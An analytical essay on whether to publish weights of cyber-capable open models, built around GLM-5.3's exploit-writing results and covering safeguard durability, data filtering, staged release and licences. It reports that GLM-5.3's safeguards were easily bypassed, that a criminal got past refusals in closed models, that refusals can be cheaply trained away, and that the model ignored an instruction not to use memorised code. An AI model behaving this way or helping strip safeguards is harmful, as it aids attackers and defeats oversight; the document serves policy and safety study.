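Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.AI had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.

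In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could build complete exploits without human help, and it expected others to catch up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 and reports that it has now caught up. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be luck. The tests also found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass. The paper quotes a 17 September assessment by CAISI that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

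日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large jump, with GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor. Earlier in the summer, AISI had warned that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview had made. GLM-5.3 repeated that leap in exploit writing in under five months.

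GLM-5.3 did less well when it had to conduct a whole attack. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each of which required the model to choose a route, carry out dependent steps and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of them and completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress starting with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. So the lag behind closed models may be longer for complete attacks than for single exploits, which fits AISI's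 earlier finding that the gap was wider on simulated networks than on short tasks.

Another test by Irregular suggests that the scores may overstate how well GLM-5.3 can find flaws in code it hasn't seen, such as a company's private software. Researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. It had evidently seen many of these programs during training, which can make an altered line easy to spot. Code it reconstructed from memory played some part in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, sometimes giving an early clue and sometimes confirming what it had already found. When the researchers then told it not to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway.

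Irregular has observed closed models using memory in the same way, so this doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between them and GLM-5.3. But a model may be less capable against unfamiliar software than its success at finding flaws in well-known open-source code suggests. This may not limit attackers much, since a great deal of the world relies on well-known open-source code.

How much GLM-5.3 added to misuse depends on what it is compared with. Most criminals could not realistically use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose who had access. Their options were weaker open models, such as Kimi K3, and closed models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models. If that holds for real attackers, the release gave criminals nearly all of the difference in capability between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

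But criminals have got a lot out of closed models too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the attacks from a copy of his working files. He was not especially skilled, and his vague instructions left the models to work out how to carry out much of the attack. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he soon got what he wanted. These models are older than the ones Fasano and colleagues tested, and companies with closed models may have improved their safeguards since. Even so, an assessor who assumed that closed models shut criminals out would have been badly wrong in this case.

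### Whether to publish weights like these

Anthropic objects to how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 because Fasano and colleagues judge that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, though they concede that defenders can use it too. Anthropic had given defenders a head start by sharing Mythos Preview with them first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This helps only if defenders can fix those flaws before a similar model is free to download, and in this case they had less than five months.

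Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave a similar warning three days after GLM-5.3's launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He was concerned about how widely open-weight models at or near the state of the art would spread the ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, which lets the companies cut off a customer who turns out to be a criminal.

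Both companies also sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and a rule against publishing cyber-capable weights would remove a much cheaper rival. Anthropic filed to go public about a month after it published its test. This commercial interest is a reason to look hard at the step from "this model can write exploits" to "publishing it makes people less safe", for which Anthropic has much less evidence. It is no reason to doubt the count of exploits, especially since a US government body and a Japanese one also found the model unusually strong.

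Nathan Lambert questioned that step on 6 October. He writes the newsletter Interconnects, has built open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and campaigns for them. In June, he and Kevin Xu had responded to a run of new American rules on AI by arguing that restricting or banning open models would be a grave mistake, because public, transparent development is safe and drives economic growth (Lambert and Xu, 2026, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*). In October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview, which people had talked about as if it were a new class of weapon. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed. Even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". Attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend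 rather than a sudden jump in danger.

He described the warnings as a prediction that events could prove wrong. It is fair to test them against events, but a month is a short time to do it. An attacker has to learn to use a new model, choose a target and break in, and the victim may not find out for months. The absence of visible harm in early October was therefore weak evidence of safety, although it counted against predictions of immediate catastrophe.

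Then came a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, including one known as PHP2Shell and another affecting the code-hosting company GitLab, and people started talking about "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He found examples of the exaggeration he had complained about, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. He also listed Anthropic's warning that the consequences "could be severe", which is harder to call exaggerated. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the whole industry maintains software.

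His best argument in the second post is that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser. A criminal would still need to get people to visit the page, get the files out, and profit from them before Mozilla fixed the browser and its users updated. If a release makes one stage much easier, the others may still limit what attackers can do. This also explains why GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos Preview at writing exploits and still complete only three of Irregular's 13 attacks.

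Others think whether to publish hardly matters any more. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He expects that everyone will eventually be able to run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer, and wants governments to focus on tightening security instead. He also points out that nobody can distinguish a criminal's request from a professional tester's without knowing who is asking, so strict refusals would hinder legitimate work. His newsletter carries sponsored interviews with the security industry, which would benefit from the policy he recommends.

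Stronger defences would help no matter which models people publish. Holding back a release can still give defenders more time, as some contributors to the deepfake project accepted. In the worked example above, delaying the release by five months prevented 120 break-ins. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how defenders use the time and what everyone else loses by waiting.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe, who has worked on AI security at Meta, a publisher of open models, thinks restriction would make people less safe. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computers, and control the software under attack, which they can check for flaws before release. He also argues that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI has less to offer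 them than it does defenders, who are losing. He notes that criminals have had AI for writing scam messages for years without transforming their business. He wants strong cyber models to be widely available in closed form, with monitoring, and American laboratories to publish more open weights.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warns that a criminal gang running an open model privately could manage teams of hacking agents as they break into networks and spread through them, with people checking in only occasionally. He also thinks attackers will avoid closed models because the companies watch for abuse. The man in Addis Ababa did use them, and got away with more than 1,000 sessions. But if Saxe is right about most attackers, closed models give defenders an advantage that open ones do not, which is a reason to publish weights more slowly than he would like.

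Defenders do outnumber attackers, as he argues, but an attacker needs only one neglected machine, and the defenders who matter most often have no security staff. A hospital that runs old software doesn't benefit from an open model if it never uses it. Open weights offer more to organisations with their own security teams, and defenders used open models while dealing with an intrusion at Hugging Face.

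*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends that developers assess both the model and the conditions into which it will be released, then choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It comes from Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that publishes open weights and so has an interest in defending the practice. Assessing the conditions is unusual, and it means that the same weights could be too dangerous to publish in April but acceptable in December, if people had fixed enough software vulnerabilities in between. The laboratory is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous skills from general ability, which would give them options besides publishing or withholding a model. Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so it could presumably have published a good general model with less of that training and kept the stronger version for vetted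 defenders.

Z.AI had commercial reasons to publish. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and planned a second listing in Shanghai. CAISI reports that Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while investors valued the company at $65 billion in mid-July. A company in that position needs to grow very fast, and a free model that ranks with the best closed ones attracts customers and attention.

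### What the attacks of autumn 2026 can show

Black October was mainly a wave of disclosures, and people usually disclose a flaw so that its owner can fix it. A sharp rise in disclosures may therefore be good news, if it means defenders are getting through the backlog. It is also dangerous, because attackers can learn from each announcement where to look before everyone has updated. Lambert reports that emergency response teams were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

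The actual harm was less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who takes the risks of AI very seriously, wrote in *AI #192* at the end of October that most of the important hacks so far had been carried out by people testing security rather than by criminals, so there had been no major damage. He did not expect this to last. News of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance broke the same day. Lambert hesitated to read much into it, because criminals were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

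By late November there was better evidence of real attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they used no new methods, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

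This directly supports the claim that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks depended on them. The NCSC named two sources of AI help, and the second was closed models. Someone who used an open model because it was cheap might have bought resold access if no open model had existed. In that case, publication saved the attacker money but added little to the harm. The rise also began within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which suggests a link, but agent tools were improving and older open models were spreading at the same time.

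Investigators usually can't tell from a victim's records which model wrote an intruder's commands, though the records may show what the intruder did and how quickly. OALABS could identify the models in the Addis Ababa case only because it obtained the attacker's files. A company that runs a closed model keeps logs and can search them when police or researchers bring it a case, but nobody keeps logs for a model on a criminal's own machine. Published cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if criminals use open ones more often, so counting cases is a poor way to compare the two.

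The kind of attack may be more informative than the number of attacks about what GLM-5.3 added. If it made the difference in writing exploits for difficult targets such as browsers, there should be more of those attacks from people who could not previously manage them. The NCSC described more attacks of familiar kinds. In June, two months before GLM-5.3's launch, Uren had written that an older open model such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 could already automate ordinary hacking of the kind the man in Addis Ababa carried out. So GLM-5.3 may have added little to the autumn's rise, but several years of open releases, each slightly more capable than the last, may together have added a good deal.

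## Preparing a model for release

Before publishing weights, a developer can choose what the model learns from, train it to refuse harmful requests, test whether the refusals survive modification, decide who gets access first, and prepare tools that help others use the model safely. Some of these measures are easier to undo than others. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out a separate filter, and with a little more effort they can train away a refusal. Adding knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is much harder.

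### Leaving knowledge out

A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Developers add refusals later, in a far shorter round of training on examples of good answers. This changes how the model responds to a question about a dangerous virus, for example, but what it learned about viruses stays in the weights. Someone can therefore undo the refusal with little further training. If the model never learned the facts, that person has to find them, turn them into training data and train the model for much longer.

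*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) measured how much difference this makes for knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One model used the whole collection, and the others used versions with documents on risky biology removed.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for technical terms from a list and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This step took little computing and cleared about 92% of the pretraining text. In the second stage, a small classifier separated the remaining documents about dangerous subjects from those that merely mentioned a pathogen. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed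 everything the word list had caught, which was 8 to 9% of the documents and included a lot of harmless biology.

They tested the finished models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder test that never showed the options together. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

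The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the best of the rival safeguards. This matters to people who modify models in good faith, because they might otherwise weaken the safeguards without noticing.

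Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody supplies at run time. When the researchers put the relevant scientific abstract next to each question, the filtered models answered well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the information.

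O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring for a very capable model, which may be much better than a novice at finding and combining the right papers. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and a model with gaps in its knowledge might also search less well. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

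The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering works for other models and subjects. The models tested were small and could not hold a conversation or act as agents. Larger ones may work out missing facts from related material. Removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models harder to corrupt, perhaps because being abusive requires no precise knowledge. OpenAI's researchers found that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering may work worst for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

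GLM-5.3 gained a dangerous skill that filtering the pretraining text would not have prevented. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from later training. Z.AI rewarded the model for finding vulnerabilities but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, did not intend it to become so much better at exploiting them. For skills like this, a developer has to be careful about which tasks it rewards as well as which documents it includes.

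Researchers at Anthropic have instead tried confining selected abilities to separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer could publish the weights without those modules. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale so far.

### Testing whether safeguards last

Most developers will publish models that have some dangerous knowledge, so they also need safeguards that are difficult to train away. A few steps of fine-tuning can remove ordinary refusals. Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, often by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model until the attacks stop working. Others have tried "unlearning", which aims to make a model forget a subject but has often hidden the knowledge without removing it.

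*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to withstand rigorous attack, including fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps. A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They used only the kinds of attack that each method's inventors had said it could resist, and found that small changes to the test could make the safeguards fail. Sometimes running the same attack with different software, or repeating it with some randomness, was enough.

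A test of this kind can only show that a safeguard survived the attacks testers tried, and a real attacker can try others. The scores may also mislead, since Qi and colleagues found that a model could do badly on a standard test of dangerous knowledge and still have the knowledge. They recommend that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. One standard rating for a safe means that an expert with common burglary tools could not open it in 15 minutes, and does not cover better tools or longer attempts.

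According to Casper and colleagues, by 2026 the best safeguards added after pretraining had lasted only several hundred steps when outside teams attacked them. The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* come from the developers' own tests. They attacked their models harder than earlier researchers had, but an independent attempt would be better evidence. Most tests also cover only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it without any training and with fewer resources.

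Even 10,000 steps is not expensive. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200 of computing. That is plausible, since the attack took O'Brien and colleagues around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The essay then asks how strong a safeguard would have to be to keep out someone with a given budget. If the effective cost of training falls by a factor r each year, a safeguard that should still cost B dollars to break after t years must today cost:

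B × r^t

Suppose the aim is to keep the cost of breaking a safeguard above $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improves, r is about 1.4 and the cost must be $27,000 today. If training methods also keep improving at their recent rate, r is about 4.2 and the cost must be $740,000. These figures are more than 100 times and about 3,700 times the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. Safeguards may be more expensive to break in larger models, but the essay found no published measurements. It concludes that safeguards are best seen as a way to gain time for other defences.

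However, O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the expense of computing, since the datasets and tests they used had cost others over $200,000 to make. They chose not to publish the documents they had filtered out. The lone-dissenter problem applies here, because once one person assembles and shares such a collection, nobody else has to pay for it.

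A developer should therefore expect someone to remove the refusals from any popular model, and should judge the release by what the model could do without them. Refusals are still worth having because they stop people who won't go to any trouble to get around them, and they protect application builders whose customers ask for something harmful.

### Choosing a release channel and supporting tools

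In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step. It might start by letting a few security teams use the model on its own servers, then sell monitored access to the public, and publish the weights last. Some companies also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on their own data without receiving the weights. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and change its mind about the release.

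Engineers have proposed more unusual ways to release a model. A developer could split the model so that part runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, make it run only on approved hardware, or publish it in an encrypted form that works only with the developer's help. Split models are slow, and users can reconstruct the withheld part if it is small. The encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

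The developer can also release a classifier with the weights to screen requests and answers, as some labs do. This gives application builders with no safety staff a starting point. Test results and a detailed model card help outsiders check the developer's claims. A watermark in the weights can help investigators recognise copies of the model, although compression or fine-tuning may erase it.

None of these techniques is mature. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems:

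| Stage | Unsolved problems |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; which abilities come from which data |
| Safeguards | Making unlearning survive tampering; implanting false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping models from using harmful information they look up |
| Testing | Shared benchmarks for tampering; deciding which modifications count as the worst case; finding the attacks and defences that matter without trying them all; testing thousands of models |
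| Staged release | Keeping the withheld part of a split model secret; making split models fast and cheap; finding out whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing | Watermarks that survive modification; working out models' ancestry on a large scale; affordable proof of how a developer trained a model |

They also checked what developers reported about ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported tampering with its own model to test the effects, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Developers may do more than they report. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these five measures, so the company's handling of GLM-5.3 a year later was a considerable change.

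### What GLM-5.3's delay bought

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and promised the weights in about two weeks. It first let security partners it had vetted try the model in controlled environments. It then opened paid access, with subscriptions from $18 a month, before releasing the weights. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on 25 August, three days early.

Defenders got a warning and some practical help. Axios reports that on launch day Z.AI opened a website disclosing more than 2,400 flaws that it said its GLM models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. Z.AI also offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source maintainers. But Z.AI had found those flaws before the delay began, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it. A volunteer maintainer who signed up for a scan on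 the first day had eleven days to get the results, write a fix and persuade users to install it.

In the earlier invented example of marginal risk, publishing a model added 24 break-ins a month, so an eleven-day delay would prevent about nine. The benefit would last longer if defenders used the time to fix vulnerabilities, but an organisation that never updates its software would gain only the eleven days.

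Z.AI had also meant to use the delay to improve the safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers still found them easy to bypass. The model card lists many benchmark scores but not what the partners found or what the company changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards improved.

Delaying publication could not give Z.AI control over the weights once they were public, as the company acknowledged when it announced the model. By early September, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Z.AI had also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the main model. If the smaller model has much of the main model's hacking ability, the delay was even less useful.

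Setting the release date in advance was probably a mistake. A fixed date lets customers plan, but it commits the developer to publishing before anybody knows what the tests will find. Z.AI could have promised to release the weights once maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws it reported, with a final deadline so that a slow maintainer could not block the release forever.

### Two plans for deciding

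After GLM-5.3's release, Z.AI and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which describes how a developer should make such decisions. It covers only open models near the frontier in at least one dangerous field and sorts them into three zones.

A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone strips its safeguards. The developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and a way to report problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, hosts and others further down the chain have to limit the damage.

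To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what a skilled person could modify it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. An unchanged model can therefore move from yellow to green if defences improve. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can withdraw public weights. Developers should review their thresholds from time to time, because small increases in risk add up.

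This is a sensible list of considerations, but it has no formula for combining them. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement, which is made by the developer, who usually wants to publish. They do recommend outside audits for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones.

They cite GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged access without saying which zone it was in. If it was green when the weights came out, Z.AI must have considered GLM-5.3 broadly acceptable even with its safeguards stripped, which its critics dispute. If it was yellow, it is hard to see how eleven days of restricted access dealt with a risk that became permanent once the weights were released. The framework would be more convincing if Z.AI, its co-author, had published its reasoning for the release.

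Thinking Machines had proposed something similar in July, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, and gave each stage of access a purpose. Defenders use the model early to find weaknesses, and vetted defenders can later fine-tune it into new security tools. Vetted safety researchers get the weights, because some faults can be found only with access to them. The public then gets monitored access, so the developer can see how people misuse the model before removing the controls.

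Thinking Machines had just released its first model, Inkling, and described how it made that decision. It ran internal tests for dangerous knowledge and for harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested the model, each for a different kind of harm. The company's researchers also trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous than other open models. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open models. Comparing a model with existing ones is a reasonable basis for one release, but it lacks the fixed, older baseline needed to detect a gradual rise in risk.

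Inkling did not go through the stages that the company recommends for more dangerous models. Its weights were available at launch, while the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small were held back for further testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison complained that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs and that the notes on training data contained almost nothing of interest.

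Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage, what should prevent that move, or how to measure whether the world is ready. It also sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the stages it recommends, so it profits when developers and customers spend time at that stage.

### What a small team can afford

A large lab can pay for all of this. It already runs the servers needed for staged access, it can hire outside testers, and filtering adds little to the cost of a pretraining run. Most builders never pretrain a model, so they inherit whatever the original developer left in the training data. They can choose a base model whose developer filtered the data, if a good one exists. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code, but the models are meant for research and are less capable than others of their size.

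Fine-tuners choose their own training data, and searching a small dataset for worrying terms takes little effort. They can test a model with *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a free set of programs that compares what the model can do with and without its safeguards. The comparison produces a copy of the model without safeguards, which the team should take care not to upload. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap grows with model size, so the test is less urgent for a small model.

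A volunteer can also stage a release by sending the model to a few experienced users a week early and asking them to look for problems. The volunteer has no servers to monitor and can't verify anyone's identity, but the green-zone requirements are enough for most derivatives, and an honest model card and a working contact address take only some time. A small team that makes a strong model much better at something dangerous has a harder problem, because it needs the same tests as a large lab and can't pay for them. It should get help from the original developer or a public institute before it publishes, or leave out the dangerous training.

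### Whether gated access defeats the purpose

Many advocates of open models object that a model isn't open if its developer controls access to it. A hospital can't use it on patient records without sending them to the developer, and a company that builds on it can suddenly lose access. The developer also chooses who may examine the model, so it can turn away the critics most likely to find something embarrassing. Large, well-known organisations pass vetting easily, but a student in a poor country may not, even though open weights were supposed to help such people most.

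Tse and colleagues reply that staged and structured access keep many of the benefits, including outside scrutiny, without the full risk of publishing the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes a similar claim for hosted fine-tuning. This is largely true of research and customisation, but people get privacy and independence from a supplier only when they have the weights. If the gate lasts a few weeks and applies to a handful of models, it does little harm, because the hospital can use an older open model in the meantime. Developers could also let an outside body choose some of the testers, so that critics are included.

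A permanent gate is much harder to justify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on "demonstrated safety". *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users, and only for approved purposes. That would let a hospital run a restricted model on its own machines. But each approved user would hold a complete copy, and a single leak would make the weights public. If 500 users each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%, by the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse. With 20 users it would be 2%, but almost everyone who wanted the weights would be unable to get them.

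## Passing rules on to people who modify a model

Most open models have no gate, so a developer who wants later builders to follow certain rules has to rely on a licence, a model card or the law. A licence makes the rules a condition of using the model, while a model card only states them. The law applies whether or not builders have read the rules, but it doesn't cover most people who modify models.

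### Licences that restrict use

Developers usually choose permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let anyone use, change and share a model for any purpose and require little more than keeping the original notices. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a permissive licence. Of the 500, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 75 had no explicit licence.

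A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, gives similar freedom to copy and modify a model but forbids certain uses. The one for the image model Stable Diffusion forbids exploitation, discrimination and some medical and legal uses, among other things. OpenRAIL licences also require anyone who publishes a derivative to impose the same restrictions on its users. Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's main models have custom licences that list forbidden uses, and Google publishes a separate list for Gemma. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the 500 models had a use policy.

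Such a licence binds whoever accepts it, and normally only the developer who granted it can sue over a breach. If somebody uses the model to turn a woman's photograph into a sexual image, she would usually have no claim under the licence, because she is not a party to it.

Licences like these are not open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids a licence from discriminating against any field of endeavour, so a ban on military use disqualifies even an otherwise generous licence. Freedom 0, which the deepfake project's leaders felt unable to give up, is the same principle. The principle also saves application builders work. Each company wrote its own list, and the lists differ, so a builder who combines several restricted models has to check and follow every list. With permissive licences, the builder can skip this.

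Some developers release models under a permissive licence but publish a separate policy restricting their use. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but has a usage policy on its website that restricts high-risk uses. Neither the licence nor the model cards mention this policy. Chae and colleagues therefore left Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500, out of their count of use policies. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, doesn't require users to accept it, and lists all the conditions for passing the work on. They conclude that it doesn't allow extra restrictions on use, so a court would probably side with someone who relied on the licence and ignored the policy.

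DeepSeek made some of its models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. It published them under an MIT licence, but each is also subject to the terms of the base model DeepSeek started from. Someone who reads only "MIT" on the page may think they have permission that DeepSeek could not give.

### Whether anyone can enforce them

The legal basis for these restrictions is weak, at least in the United States. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that a licence is permission to do something the licensor could otherwise forbid. Software licences work because copyright protects code that people write. A model's weights, however, are produced by a training algorithm, and the law may treat them as purely functional. If so, copyright would not protect them, and the developer may have nothing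 to license.

A developer could argue instead that the user had agreed to a contract. But a contract binds only the people who made it, and some American courts will not enforce one that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are also sceptical of terms that a website only links to, unless the user had proper notice of them. The contract argument gets weaker with each copy. If a volunteer compresses Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, and uploads it without its licence, the next person to download it will not have seen the laboratory's terms or agreed to them.

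No court had settled these questions when Henderson and Lemley wrote, partly because no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, though companies had suspended accounts. Stable Diffusion was an ideal test case, since its terms would prohibit sexual images made without consent and many people had used it to make them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images, but the case relied on California's business law, so it didn't depend on whether the licence was valid.

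Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons for many of these terms to be unenforceable. Developers can use them to deter honest research or to stop competitors from building on their work. Enforcing them would also give developers something like ownership of what copyright law leaves free. Henderson and Lemley would rather legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, though they acknowledge that this leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse.

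The usual reply is that companies comply even when hobbyists do not. A company has lawyers who read licences, customers who ask about them and money to lose, so it may follow a doubtful term to avoid becoming the test case. A hobbyist with only a username has little reason to worry about this. The reply is plausible, and it fits uses that many licences forbid, such as making automated decisions about people or giving medical advice, which organisations tend to do openly in products that others can examine. But someone who writes malware is already breaking the criminal law and is unlikely to be put off by a licence.

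A company that dislikes a restriction can often pick a comparable model with a permissive licence, so a restrictive licence may only change which model it uses. Chae and colleagues argue that use policies can still establish shared expectations, and suggest supporting the policies with consent screens at download, user reports and removal by hosts. They say researchers still need to find out whether any of this reduces misuse.

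### How restrictions disappear

Even a company that wants to comply has to know which restrictions apply. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how long restrictions stay visible as people modify models. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted more than a million links between a model and another made directly from it. They used a program to classify each model's licence by whether it restricted harmful uses. The program was right on 95% of the 200 licences that a person also checked.

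They started with 1,916 original models whose licences had restrictions, and followed their descendants. The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is one act of fine-tuning, compression, merging or similar. After h steps, the share is roughly:

(1/2)^(h / 1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. If Heron had a responsible AI licence, only about a third of the models two steps away from it would still show a restriction. The rest may still be subject to the original terms, because Xu and colleagues measured public evidence of restrictions, not their legal force. But people who download those models have no easy way to find out.

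Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public licence information whether a restriction applied. A clear permissive licence could count as an answer, but a missing licence did not, nor did a licence on a model if any of its ancestors lacked one. An outsider could tell for 38% of direct derivatives. The share rose above half at some distances between two and four steps, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", the first distance at which the share is 20% or less.

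The horizon depends heavily on the 20% threshold, and at 40% it would be one step instead of seven. An outsider already can't get an answer for most direct derivatives, so the seven-step figure makes the problem sound more remote than it is. The records may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the program counted a licence as missing whenever it could not classify it.

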